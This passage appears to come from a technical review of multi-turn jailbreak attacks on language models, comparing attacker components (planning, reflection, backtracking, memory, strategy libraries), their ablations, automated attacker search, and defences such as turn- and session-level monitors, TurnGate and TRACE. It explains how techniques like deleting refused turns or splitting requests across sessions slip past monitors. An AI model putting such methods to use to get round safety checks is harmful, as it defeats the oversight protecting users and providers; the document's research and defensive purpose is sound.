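Reflection raised the StrongREJECT score by 0.149 on o3 but by only 0.006 on Opus 4.1, while backtracking raised it by 0.025 on o3 and 0.174 on Opus 4.1. These differences are too large to dismiss as noise, so the component that helps most against one model can be nearly useless against another.

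In this ablation, reflection means the attacker receives a score and feedback from a separate model. The baseline already has a form of self-criticism in GOAT's notes on each reply. The 0.149 gain on o3 therefore measures what outside feedback adds for an attacker that can already reflect, and an attacker without that ability might gain a different amount.

The smaller effects also depend on the metric. On o3, the planner raised the StrongREJECT score by 0.012 and lowered the yes-or-no rate by 0.008, so it had no clear effect. On Opus 4.1, the library added slightly more than the planner to the StrongREJECT score (0.034 versus 0.029) but much less to the yes-or-no rate (0.008 versus 0.053). *PLAGUE* calls the library the second most important component on Opus 4.1, but that holds only for the StrongREJECT score.

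Every version could send at most six messages per request, but the complete system sent o3 an average of 3.85, a quarter more than GOAT's 3.08. Unlike the other parts, the planner uses some messages to prepare the conversation, which GOAT could use for the request itself. The planner's small net gain might therefore be larger with a higher limit.

Another test on Opus 4.1 replaced GOAT with Crescendo. With backtracking and reflection, the StrongREJECT score was 0.601 using ActorAttack's planner and 0.673 using PLAGUE's own. This compares the planners more directly than the stepwise table does, because the other named parts stayed the same. However, PLAGUE's planner normally reads examples from the library, so the library may account for part of the 0.072 difference.

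### Individual effects and interactions

*PLAGUE* adds its parts in only one order, and a different order could have credited them with very different gains. Let $v(S)$ be the score of an attacker with the set of parts $S$, and let $B$ stand for backtracking and $R$ for reflection. The gain that the table credits to reflection is

$$v(B,R) - v(B) = \underbrace{v(R) - v(\varnothing)}_{\text{reflection alone}} + \underbrace{v(B,R) - v(B) - v(R) + v(\varnothing)}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

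The left side is 0.149 on o3. Splitting it into the two terms on the right requires $v(R)$, the score of an attacker that reflects but doesn't backtrack, but the ablation doesn't include such an attacker.

Very different explanations therefore fit the same numbers. Reflection might add 0.149 whether or not the attacker backtracks, which would make the interaction zero. Alternatively, reflection might add nothing while the target's refusals remain in its context, which would make $v(R) = 0.587$ and the entire 0.149 interaction. If *PLAGUE* had added reflection before backtracking, the score with both would still be 0.761, but the gain measured for each would depend on which explanation is correct. Reflection's gain would be 0.149 under the first explanation. Under the second, it would be zero, and backtracking's gain would be 0.174.

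An interaction of this kind is plausible, since R³ did well only when it both deleted failed turns and remembered them. But the result for Opus 4.1 would need a different explanation, because backtracking produced nearly all of the gain there before the attacker received any feedback. Feedback may be of little use against that model, or feedback and backtracking may both help the attacker recover from refusals, so that whichever is added first produces most of the gain. Testing a version with reflection alone would distinguish these possibilities too.

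Removing one component at a time from a finished system has a related problem. If two components do the same job, removing either one barely weakens the attack, so both look unnecessary even though the attack needs at least one of them. Adding components in sequence gives all the credit to whichever of the two was added first. Both methods are valid, but each measures a component's contribution only in combination with the other components present.

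MT-JailBench has the same limitation on most of its targets. The results for Crescendo, X-Teaming and CrescendoX cover three of the four ways to combine the two generators with the two sets of other modules. The fourth combines X-Teaming's generator with Crescendo's refinement and flow control, and MT-JailBench tested it only on GPT-4o, in the module swaps. For the other 20 targets, we therefore can't tell whether Crescendo's generator would be as valuable with Crescendo's own modules as it is with X-Teaming's.

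### Fixed strategies and adaptive planners

MT-JailBench found that Crescendo, which uses one fixed strategy, often matched or beat an attack that devises a new strategy for each request. Li and colleagues found that more adaptive planners did better, and that an agent-based planner beat a fixed one on all four targets. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two papers use "fixed" to mean different things.

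Crescendo adapts each message to the target's replies, unlike the fixed planner in the other experiment. Zhang and colleagues call Crescendo's strategy fixed because it is the same for every request. Li and colleagues classify Crescendo as adaptive, so its success doesn't contradict their result.

Message limits explain more of the difference. MT-JailBench used the same 5-point judge for Crescendo and X-Teaming in three experiments with different message limits. The table shows their success rates in per cent.

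| Target | Crescendo, 10 messages | X-Teaming, 10 messages | Crescendo, 20 messages | X-Teaming, 20 messages | Crescendo, 50 messages | X-Teaming, 50 messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 79.3 | 71.7 | 78.6 | 81.8 | 74.2 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5 | 24.8 | 31.8 | 25.2 | 32.7 | 24.1 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.0 | 69.2 | 68.6 | 74.2 | 72.3 | 89.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.9 | 45.3 | 57.9 | 47.8 | 61.0 | 76.6 |

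Crescendo led on three targets with a budget of ten messages, on one with 20 and on none with 50. Its results hardly changed as the budget grew, while X-Teaming's rose sharply between 20 and 50 messages. With 50 messages, X-Teaming could try up to ten strategies, starting again whenever one failed, but the smaller budgets allowed it only one. Crescendo couldn't restart under any budget.

The planner's advantage at 50 messages could therefore come from restarting. The sampling experiment supports this interpretation, because Crescendo's generator did about as well as X-Teaming's once it could also restart. A planner that writes a new strategy for each attempt restarts by design, but an attacker with one strategy can restart too.

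The attacker model may also matter. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to plan and write the attacks, while Zhang and colleagues used the much smaller Qwen2.5-32B. Mastermind was about half as successful against GPT-5 with a weaker planner. A small model could be good at continuing a conversation but poor at deciding when to change course, which would favour Crescendo's simpler design.

The results consistently show that an attacker benefits from reading the target's replies. The evidence that a separate written plan helps is weaker, because such a plan added little to GOAT in *PLAGUE* and wasn't necessary for Crescendo.

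SEMA complicates this account because it writes all its messages in advance and still beats most attackers that react to replies. Its successor, SEMA-Auto, reads the replies and averaged 82.2% on HarmBench across five targets, compared with 67.4% for SEMA. The gap was only 4.4 points on Llama-3.1-8B, which both had trained against, but 23.3 points on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which neither had. Training against a target can apparently replace some of the need to react to its replies, so reacting helps more on unfamiliar targets. The two attackers also have different base models and training methods, so reading the replies may not account for the whole gap.

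These comparisons are harder to make on newer target models because untrained attacks rarely succeed against them. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-6 Astra, Crescendo succeeded on 6 of 159 HarmBench requests (3.8%) and X-Teaming on 10 (6.3%). At such low rates, even a component that doubled an attack's success rate would be hard to distinguish from chance on a benchmark of this size.

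## Which combinations have been tested and which have not

To learn how two components of an attacker work together, researchers have to test it with each component alone, with both and with neither. For most pairs, they haven't tested at least one of these versions. Counting the untested combinations requires describing all the attacks in the same terms, but papers that classify the attacks differ on which components to count, and sometimes on whether an attack has a given component.

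### PLAGUE's feature table

*PLAGUE* compares its attacker with four earlier ones under six headings.

| Method | Lifelong learning | Planning module | Reflection module | Open source | Back tracking | External knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Crescendo | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| GOAT | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| ActorAttack | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
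| PLAGUE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Open source" describes whether the code is available, so only the other five features are design features. Each is either present or absent, which allows $2^5 = 32$ combinations, and the five methods cover five of them. Crescendo, GOAT and ActorAttack have only one design feature each, so they look like pure examples of backtracking, outside knowledge and planning, respectively.

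The paper's text doesn't match its table. The text credits Crescendo with a feedback or reflection module, but the table gives it none. The text also says that RACE refines a plan, but the table gives RACE no planning module. Both mismatches may come from what the table counts as a module. PLAGUE has a separate model that scores replies and a separate planning phase. If a "yes" requires a separate component like these, an attacker that does the same job within its main instructions gets a "no". The table doesn't state such a rule, though, and readers could easily take "no" to mean that the attacker lacks the ability.

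### MT-JailBench's five modules

Zhang and colleagues assume that every attack has the same five modules and record how each one works.

| Attack | Judge | Strategy | Message writing | Refinement | Flow control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 5-point | Fixed | During the conversation | Response-driven | Refusal-guided |
| Chain of Attack | Yes or no | Fixed | Beforehand | Response-driven | Similarity-guided |
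| ActorAttack | 5-point | New for each request | Beforehand | Response-driven | Refusal-guided |
| FITD | Yes or no | Fixed | Beforehand | Interpolation | Refusal-guided |
| X-Teaming | 5-point | New for each request | During the conversation | TextGrad | Score-guided |

These labels allow $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 = 72$ combinations, and the five attacks again use five of them. Some attacks share a label but use different procedures. For example, three attacks have "response-driven" refinement, but Chain of Attack also keeps the new message's similarity score close to the original's, and ActorAttack also consults its initial questions.

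The benchmark can also swap the modules themselves. Five message generators, five refinement methods and five flow controllers give 125 possible attackers. The experiments swapped one module at a time and kept only the best version at each step, so they tested at most $5 + 4 + 4 = 13$ of these. Zhang and colleagues say they did not intend an exhaustive search.

A bigger limitation for comparing designs is that the modules leave out persistent learning, as well as reflection and memory. Two attackers could have the same entry in every column even if one started each attack with a library of past successes and the other started without one.

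### The 2026 review's coding of 45 methods

In their 2026 review, Li and colleagues screened 60 records and kept 45 attack methods, along with 11 surveys, benchmarks and similar studies. They gave each method one or more of four labels, according to where the attacker organises its harmful purpose:

- escalation, in which earlier messages change how the target interprets later ones;
- strategy refinement, in which the attacker sets or revises an explicit strategy;
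- branching, in which the attacker coordinates several related lines of conversation;
- session splitting, in which it divides the request among separate sessions and combines the answers.

By this coding, 23 methods combine escalation with strategy refinement, and another 11 use escalation alone. Eight use branching and three use session splitting, and most of these also have other labels. The four labels allow 15 combinations, counting single labels, and the 45 methods cover seven of them.

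Two reviewers labeled the 45 methods independently. They agreed on 40 and settled the other five by discussion. If they had assigned label sets at random in the final proportions, they would have agreed on only about a third of the methods, so the labels seem fairly reliable. They disagreed mainly about whether an attacker updated its strategy during the attack or only while preparing it, and whether its branches were coordinated.

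The review's labels, even when reliable, can be too broad to distinguish between attack designs. Crescendo, ActorAttack, GOAT, GALA, X-Teaming, Mastermind, SEMA and PLAGUE all belong to the group of 23, although they differ in almost every component this reference describes. Memory appears only in a side column on supporting resources, where the label "tool" also covers retrieval, optimisation and code assembly. Mastermind has that label and a note about its knowledge base, but PLAGUE, which also retrieves past successes from a library, has no supporting resource listed. The review also omits some multi-turn attacks, including MUSE and CKA-Agent.

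### One attack under several labels

Papers describe ActorAttack in very different ways. *PLAGUE*'s table lists planning as ActorAttack's only design feature. Zhang and colleagues say that it writes its messages beforehand but rewords them in response to the target. In the Mastermind paper, Li and colleagues call it context-free because it mostly follows a predetermined sequence of questions. The 2026 review lists it among attacks that adapt their strategy to feedback, and Wei and colleagues group it with attacks that write their messages during the conversation.

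Much of the disagreement comes from ActorAttack's optional last step, which rewords refused questions or restarts. The attack follows a script unless it includes this step, which makes it somewhat adaptive. A paper that reports a result for "ActorAttack" therefore needs to specify whether it used the step.

SEMA raises a similar problem. The 2026 review includes it among attacks that use feedback to adjust their strategy during the attack, but SEMA's attacker gets its feedback during training and writes the whole script before the target replies. The two reviewers disagreed over the same distinction.

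### The main methods under one set of definitions

The next table applies this report's definitions to twelve methods. "Memory" means the attacker has access to earlier turns when it writes its main messages. A question mark means that published descriptions conflict or that the answer depends on how strictly the definition is read.

| Method | Planning | Reflection | Backtracking | Memory | Persistent learning | External knowledge |
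|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | No | No? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes? |
| Chain of Attack | Yes | No? | Yes | No? | No | Yes? |
| ActorAttack | Yes | No | No? | No? | No | Yes? |
| GOAT | No? | Yes? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| RACE | Yes? | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| X-Teaming | Yes | No? | Yes? | Yes | No | Yes? |
| GALA | No? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SEMA | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
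| TROJail | No? | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mastermind | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No |
| PLAGUE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R³ | No? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The table leaves out refinement because most of these methods reword failed messages in some way. It also leaves out attacks that search several branches, such as Tempest and MUSE, because dropping a branch is hard to compare with deleting an exchange.

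Of the 72 cells, 19 have a question mark, and ten of those concern planning or reflection. Crescendo's attacker receives a score but never has to explain a failure, so it doesn't reflect by the definition used here. Chain of Attack decides what to do by comparing similarity scores, yet the 2026 review groups it with attackers that reflect on their failures. GOAT comments on every reply, but a comment doesn't always diagnose a failure. R³ keeps a list of approaches that remain open, which could count as a plan under a loose definition.

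The doubts about external knowledge have a different cause, which is how strictly the term is defined. Crescendo and Chain of Attack include example prompts in their instructions. ActorAttack uses predefined types of actor, and X-Teaming specifies what each plan should contain. All of this comes from outside the attacks, but a stricter definition could require a list or library like GOAT's. Persistent learning is the only column without a question mark, because an attacker either carries something into its next attack or does not.

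### How much of the space is empty

Six yes-or-no features allow $2^6 = 64$ combinations. Sixteen of them are impossible, because a diagnosis that the attacker uses in later turns is a kind of memory. The twelve methods each have a different combination, so they cover 12 of the remaining 48. Reading a disputed cell differently can change this count. For instance, if R³'s list of open approaches is a plan, R³ has the same combination as RACE and the count falls to eleven.

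Researchers don't need to fill every empty cell. If effects involving three or more parts are negligible, a model of the success rate has 22 parameters: one baseline, six for the separate parts and 15 for the pairs. Estimating them would take at least 22 suitably chosen versions of one attacker, run on the same target with the same judge and query budget. The twelve methods in the table can't be used for this because they also differ in their instructions, attacker models and judges.

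Interactions are also harder to measure than simple differences. Suppose researchers run the four versions needed for one pair of parts on $n$ requests each. If the runs are independent and each version succeeds about half the time, the standard error of the interaction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.25}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The standard error of the interaction is about 8 percentage points with the 159 HarmBench requests that many studies use, so even a 15-point interaction would be less than two standard errors from zero. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take 1,600 requests per version. Running every version on the same requests should also reduce it, because some requests are hard for all versions.

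*When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) crosses several search methods with different kinds of memory, but in ordinary agents rather than jailbreak attacks. In two database-query examples, tree search with written reflections found the right answer, while tree search without memory and independent attempts with reflections did not. The proposed explanation is that tree search scores several possible next steps and picks the one the reflection inspired, whereas an independent attempt has no such selection step. Two examples can't establish that search method and memory interact. Three of the paper's comparisons between memory and no memory, each on 43 to 51 examples, found no statistically significant difference.

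### Combinations that no method contains

Among the twelve methods, only PLAGUE and Mastermind both backtrack and learn across attacks, and both also plan and reflect. It is therefore unknown whether backtracking, which deletes failed turns, matters as much when the attacker already has lessons from earlier attacks, or whether those lessons prevent most of the failures.

Persistent learning without planning has been partly tested. TROJail learns by updating its weights and writes each message without an explicit plan, although training may have taught it to look ahead. GALA keeps a guide to tactics but has no clear plan for the whole conversation. PLAGUE and Mastermind give their stored strategies to a planner. Without its planner, PLAGUE would have no component to read the library, so the measured gain from the library comes from the two components together. AutoDAN-Turbo shows that a library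 can work without a conversation plan, but it sends only single prompts, so there is no conversation to plan.

None of the text-based multi-turn methods described here keeps lessons from both successful and failed attempts for use on later requests. This includes *PLAGUE*, although it says that an effective attacker should learn from both kinds of attempt in memory.

GALA's ablation is one of the few to test two multi-turn components in all four combinations (neither, each alone, and both). Using both of its kinds of learning gained one point more than the sum of the gains from using each alone. With 100 requests per version, the standard error of that one-point difference is about 7.5 points if the runs were independent, so the two kinds of learning could strongly reinforce each other or largely duplicate each other.

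None of the 45 methods in the 2026 review is labeled with both branching and session splitting. The review's experiments test neither component, so they give no estimate of each one's separate effect, which would be needed to estimate any interaction between them.

### Combinations that exist but remain unseparated

PLAGUE has every feature in the table, but its main ablation tests only a few versions. Backtracking, reflection, a planner and a library can each be added to GOAT or left out, which gives 16 possible attackers. Excluding the four that have a library but no planner leaves 12, and *PLAGUE* tests five of them. None of the five has reflection without backtracking or a planner without reflection.

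Mastermind's planner both diagnoses a failed plan and writes the next one, so removing the planner would not show how much the diagnosis improves the next plan.

X-Teaming's ablation doesn't separate the effect of the verifier's explanation from the effect of discarding weaker replies, so it doesn't show whether critique and backtracking depend on each other.

Coordinated branches and sessions have the least evidence of this kind. Some code for such attacks is public, but Li and colleagues found none suitable for the component ablations in their review, so they analysed the 11 methods with branching or session splitting without running experiments on them. The NEXUS team ran its own ablation, but neither that ablation nor Tempest's results isolate the effect of sharing information between branches. In session splitting, the attacker combines the answers itself, so an ablation would also have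 to account for what the attacker model can write unaided, as with CKA-Agent.

### AgenticRed: automated search over attacker designs

Researchers have built most of these combinations by hand. Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTICRED*, automated the design of single-turn attackers. Their system, AgenticRed, uses a language model as a "meta agent" that writes the program for an entire attacker. It starts from an archive of two existing designs and their success rates. In each generation, the system does the following:

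- the meta agent studies the archive and writes several new attackers;
- the program tests them on a small set of requests and returns any errors for correction;
- the attacker with the highest success rate goes on to a full evaluation;
- the program adds that attacker and its result to the archive.

Later generations also receive a record of failed and successful prompts. New attackers check the failures to avoid repeating them. When the goal is variety, the search compares each new successful prompt with the earlier successes to measure how different it is. This record is a form of memory, though it contains single messages rather than conversations.

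With GPT-5 as the meta agent, AgenticRed's search produced attackers that succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests against Llama-2-7B, 98% against Llama-3-8B and 100% against Qwen3-8B. Adversarial Reasoning, a hand-designed method that inspired part of the archive, scored 60%, 88% and 80% on the same models. AgenticRed's attackers also scored 100% on GPT-5.1 and 88% on GPT-5.2, two models the search had never used. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, X-Teaming scored 67.9% and AgenticRed 60%, but Yuan and colleagues took the competing results from another paper.

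The search selects for responses that the judge counts as successes. Five people assessed a sample of 200 responses, and the majority rejected about 9% of those the judge had counted as successes. Average StrongREJECT scores were 0.58 on Llama-2-7B and 0.59 on Llama-3-8B, much lower than the success rates, although a quality score and a success rate are not directly comparable.

AgenticRed could help fill gaps because it can produce and run many designs under the same conditions without a person writing each one. But its results depend heavily on where the search starts. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger design from the archive, the search stopped improving after the second generation. The search also didn't match the original results when they replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1 as the meta agent.

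The designs also converge. In one run of ten generations, prompt templates and genetic operators each appeared ten times, and another familiar technique appeared eight times. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the meta agent's training on published red-teaming research. A search that keeps returning to known designs will leave much of the design space untested. Its measure of variety also rewards differences between prompts rather than differences between attackers.

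AgenticRed's scores are also a poor basis for estimating what each part contributes. A new attacker can differ from its predecessors in many ways at once, and only the best one in each generation gets a full evaluation. An ablation also needs results from the weaker versions, to show how much worse the attacker does without a given part. AgenticRed searches only for single-turn attacks, so it doesn't test conversation plans or edits to the target's history. Yuan and colleagues mention EvoSynth, a related system that evolves multi-turn attacks, but it evolves a program for each request. Its success rate therefore combines results from different attackers, and estimating the effect of any one part would require identifying the programs that contained it and rerunning them without it.

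## What the components imply for defence

A provider sees only the requests that reach its servers and the replies its model writes, not the attacker's plan, notes or diagnoses. How much it can infer from these messages depends partly on how many it reads together.

### What a monitor has to read

In their 2026 review, Li and colleagues distinguish three observation scopes for a deployed monitor. A turn-level monitor inspects the current message, the current reply or both. A session-level monitor reads the full history of one conversation. A cross-session monitor analyses several conversations, or several branches of one search, together. According to the review, detecting attacks that escalate or revise a strategy usually requires a session-level monitor, while detecting branching and session splitting requires a cross-session monitor.

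Their coding of individual methods is less clear-cut. It lists Crescendo as session-level for its escalation and turn-level for its changes of strategy. The scope seems to depend on which part of an attack the monitor is trying to detect, so it makes sense to assign scopes to components.

| Component | What reaches the provider | Smallest useful scope |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A sequence of topics that leads towards the request | Whole conversation |
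| Refinement | A refused question in new words | Whole conversation |
| Reflection | A change of approach after a refusal | Whole conversation |
| Backtracking | Two requests with the same opening but different continuations | Linked requests |
| Within-conversation memory | At most, a mention of an exchange that is missing from the history | Whole conversation |
| Persistent learning | Similar conversations about different requests | Linked conversations |
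| External knowledge | A known persuasion technique | One message, if the technique fits in one |

Backtracking also hides refinement and reflection. Once the attacker has deleted a refused question, the conversation no longer shows that the next question is a second try. Mistakes can still reveal a deletion, as when R³'s attacker praised a description that was no longer in the target's history. If the attacker learns on a sandbox model or through training, the target's provider sees no trace of that learning until the attack begins.

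### Checking single messages and single replies

Li and colleagues conclude that turn-level safety mechanisms are "structurally insufficient". They reason that a monitor reading one message at a time lacks the information it needs, and that a more accurate classifier can't supply it. They base this on the design of the attacks and did not test any monitors.

The argument is convincing for checks on the user's messages but less so for checks on replies, which it also counts as turn-level. Most studies count an attack as successful when a judge finds that a single reply fulfils the prohibited request. A monitor that checks replies would therefore receive the harmful text itself, even if the rest of the conversation was innocent.

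Some replies are revealing only in context. If the party guest asks whether the film is the one he named earlier and the assistant answers "yes", the reply alone reveals nothing. A reply check also has too little information when the attacker collects harmless-looking answers and combines them itself, as CKA-Agent does.

Shen and colleagues tested standard safety classifiers on conversations generated with CKA-Agent. The classifiers received the conversation history, the new message and the target model's draft reply, yet Llama Guard missed 99.8% of the attacks and Qwen Guard missed 78.8%. A classifier trained to detect explicit violations can therefore miss these attacks even when it has access to the whole conversation.

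In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) found that a defence's effect varied more across other attacks. A version of Llama Guard adapted to conversations cut FITD's success rate from 80.8% to 25.8% and Crescendo's from 74.2% to 49.1%, but it cut X-Teaming's only from 90.8% to 89.2%.

Checking each turn separately can also produce more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one turn in about 18% of harmless ten-turn conversations.

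*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) compares scoring each turn separately with scoring the whole conversation at once, using 2,400 conversations and detectors not trained on multi-turn data. In one configuration, scoring each turn missed 5.4% of malicious conversations and wrongly flagged 89.4% of harmless ones, while scoring the whole conversation missed 10.6% and wrongly flagged 74.8%. Both false-alarm rates are far too high for practical use, so the test mainly shows that detectors built for single prompts work badly on multi-turn conversations.

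A provider could instead combine the scores of separate turns, but averaging them can hide a single dangerous turn. A conversation with nine turns scored at 0.1 risk and one at 0.9 averages 0.18, which is lower than the average for ten turns that each score 0.2. Averaging is inherently insufficient, according to an analysis cited in *Cognitive Firewall* (2026). Some newer defences combine evidence across turns in other ways. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes SafeDream, which accumulates a learned estimate of safety over the conversation, and G-Guard, which represents links between turns as a graph.

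The timing of a check also matters. The defence in *THRD* (2026) judges the whole conversation, but it evaluates each reply only after delivering it and uses the result at the next turn. The rationale is that one partly helpful reply rarely completes a harmful task. When a single reply does complete the task, the reply check comes too late to block it.

### A provider's record of refused exchanges

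Novikova and colleagues propose that providers counter backtracking by keeping their own records of refused or abandoned exchanges, or by condensing those exchanges into a short safety signal for the model or a monitor. An attacker could then delete a refusal from the history it sends, but not from the provider's record.

Novikova and colleagues haven't tested this proposal, but their ablation gives a rough idea of how much it could help. When R³ left failed turns in the target's history, its average success rate was 15.5 points lower than when it deleted them. A record that restored those turns might have a similar effect on this attack. Including abandoned exchanges as well as refusals matters because R³ also deletes replies that merely fail to raise its risk score.

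Showing the record to the model could sometimes backfire, since Jordan found that a refusal left in the conversation made some Claude models more willing to answer mild requests. Giving the record only to a separate monitor would avoid this.

The provider would also have to recognise which requests belong together. It could compare their openings or group them by account, but an attacker who spread requests over several accounts would weaken both methods. When a business serves many customers through one account, the provider might count one customer's refusals against another.

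Such records reduce users' privacy, because the provider would retain exchanges that users believed they had removed, including sensitive questions that the model had refused by mistake. Storing a score that expires after a short time would expose less than storing the text, but it would make mistakes harder to correct, since nobody could check what produced the score.

False alarms could be common because people often edit or resend messages for ordinary reasons, and software developers may run the same opening hundreds of times in tests. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a signal flags 90% of attacks and 1% of other conversations. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 90 attacks and 9,999 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. A signal this weak could reasonably trigger a closer check by another system, but it would be a poor basis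 for blocking users.

### TurnGate: stopping the decisive reply

TurnGate is the monitor that Wei and colleagues retrained with shorter reward windows at almost no loss of performance. It reads the conversation, the new message and the target's drafted reply, then decides whether to deliver the reply. Shen and colleagues define the right turn to block as

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{Suff}(D_t, x) = 1\}.$$

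Here $D_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, including the drafted reply, and $x$ is the harmful objective. $\text{Suff}$ equals 1 when $D_t$ would be enough for a capable person to achieve $x$. This never happens in a harmless conversation, so $t^*$ is infinite. TurnGate never receives $x$ and has to judge from the conversation alone.

Shen and colleagues trained and tested the monitor on conversations that CKA-Agent produced from 400 harmful requests about chemistry and cybersecurity, and on others generated from 400 harmless requests with similar vocabulary. Each request produced 20 conversations, and the test used requests left out of training. In the table, a missed attack is one that the monitor blocked too late or not at all.

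| Monitor | Reads drafted reply | Harmless conversations passed (%) | Attacks missed (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard | Yes | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2, full conversation | Yes | 82.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | No | 64.8 | 41.2 |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | Yes | 84.0 | 37.9 |
| TurnGate | Yes | 83.4 | 17.7 |

Reinforcement learning more than halved the number of missed attacks and barely changed how many harmless conversations passed. The benefit of reading the drafted reply is less clear. GPT-5.2 missed more attacks when it could read replies, but it also blocked fewer harmless conversations. The two GPT-5.2 monitors also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading replies.

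TurnGate blocked 41.4% of attacks at exactly the right turn and another 40.9% too early, before the conversation contained enough information to cause harm. An early block still stops the attack, and Shen and colleagues give it partial credit of $\eta/t^*$, where $\eta$ is the turn of the block and $t^*$ is the dangerous turn. Their scores imply that this ratio averaged about 0.46, so early blocks came, on average, about halfway to the dangerous turn.

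The defence wrongly blocked 16.6% of the harmless conversations in this test, which is the main drawback for ordinary users. Shen and colleagues deliberately made these conversations resemble attacks, so the rate should be lower in everyday use. Students and professionals who ask detailed questions about chemistry or computer security would probably be blocked more often than other users.

Shen and colleagues also tested TurnGate against an adaptive attacker, CKA-Agent, which attacked the protected model directly and changed course whenever TurnGate blocked a reply. With a budget of five attempts, CKA-Agent succeeded on 26% of requests. With 25 attempts, its success rate was below 68%, compared with nearly 77% against the best competing defence. Repeated attempts thus remove much of TurnGate's protection.

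CKA-Agent had also generated TurnGate's training data, which may have made its attacks easier to recognise. TurnGate still reduced the success of a different attack, though by less. It was also less accurate on unfamiliar subjects. When Shen and colleagues trained it only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% when they trained it on cybersecurity. None of these tests used an attacker trained specifically to defeat TurnGate.

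### TRACE: reasoning before each reply

In TRACE, Miah and colleagues build the monitoring into the target model. Before each reply, the model checks the conversation for signs of manipulation, writes out the most plausible innocent and malicious interpretations of the user's purpose, and scores each from 1 to 10. It uses these to derive an overall risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers fully, answers cautiously or declines. Considering both interpretations is meant to stop the model from deciding too early to refuse or comply.

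The training data include 4,000 attack conversations from five methods, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 that are sensitive but harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled them with the reasoning that TRACE should learn. The reinforcement learning stage penalises a one-point underestimate of the risk twice as heavily as a one-point overestimate.

Miah and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different defences on 120 unfamiliar harmful requests. X-Guard is a defence trained on X-Teaming's conversations, and STAIR trains a model to reason about the safety of individual prompts. The last column is the average result of two tests with harmless but sensitive prompts. All figures are percentages.

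| Defence | X-Teaming success | Crescendo success | FITD success | Average success of seven attacks | Harmless prompts fully answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90.8 | 74.2 | 80.8 | 74.9 | 93.0 |
| Llama Guard | 89.2 | 49.1 | 25.8 | 55.1 | 90.3 |
| X-Guard | 58.3 | 28.3 | 37.5 | 44.4 | 87.5 |
| STAIR | 44.2 | 10.0 | 24.2 | 31.4 | 53.1 |
| TRACE | 20.8 | 14.2 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 93.3 |

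TRACE had the lowest attack success rate on six of the seven attacks, and STAIR beat it only on Crescendo. TRACE's training data did not include two of the attacks, FITD and AMA. AMA, which uses analogies, succeeded 19.2% of the time. The same training lowered average attack success against Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%, so the method works on more than one target model.

TRACE answered about as many harmless prompts as the undefended model, while STAIR answered far fewer. But these tests used single prompts, so they don't measure how often TRACE would interrupt a long, legitimate conversation on a sensitive subject. TRACE also adds delay and expense because it writes an average of 251 tokens of reasoning before each reply in an ordinary conversation, compared with 594 for STAIR.

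During attacks, TRACE detected manipulation on 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, and it declined 76% of requests at the seventh turn. This fits with evidence accumulating over a conversation, but the later turns may not be representative, because attacks that succeed early stop and leave a larger share of attacks that the model is already resisting.

Miah and colleagues measure how much harder TRACE makes an attack by dividing the attacker's average effort per request by its success rate. By this measure, each successful X-Teaming attack took 6.4 times as much effort with TRACE as without it. The lower success rate accounts for a factor of about 4.4, and longer attacks account for the rest. The reported factor for another attack, ICON, is 122, but its success rate of 1.7% corresponds to only two successes in 120 requests.

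Several of the attacks tested against TRACE adapt to the target's replies, including its refusals. No attack in the main evaluation used knowledge of how TRACE works, and Miah and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge could help an attacker manipulate or avoid its reasoning. AutoDAN-Turbo, the single-turn attack with a strategy library, succeeded more often against TRACE when given more attempts, rising from 11.7% of requests with three attempts to 38.3% with ten.

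Other recent designs infer the user's purpose before answering. In *Robust Critics* (2026), the model generates several hypotheses about what the user wants and uses them to write its reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent and then commit to a decision before responding. One version can steer the conversation in a safe direction instead of refusing, which may suit users whose purpose is unclear.

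### Training on multi-turn attacks

A simpler approach is to train the target on attack conversations paired with safe replies. Rahman and colleagues used X-Teaming to create XGuard-Train, a set of 30,000 conversations based on 10,000 harmful requests. It is about 20 times the size of SafeMTData, an earlier collection by the ActorAttack team. Rahman and colleagues report that models trained on 14,000 XGuard-Train conversations resisted multi-turn attacks 28.3% better than models trained on SafeMTData.

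Results for Llama-3-8B show the danger of training against a single attack. After the model was trained on SafeMTData, ActorAttack succeeded on 21.4% of requests, down from 79.0%. X-Teaming, however, succeeded on 91.8%, slightly more than its 85.5% against the ordinary model. The training made the model more resistant to ActorAttack's kind of conversation but not to a different planner.

X-Guard's results in the table above are an outside test of training on X-Teaming's own conversations. X-Teaming's success rate fell by 32.5 points but was still 58.3%, and Chain of Attack still succeeded 79.2% of the time. In one of the two harmless tests, X-Guard fully answered 83.3% of prompts, compared with 93.2% for the undefended model, so the extra safety came with some unnecessary refusals.

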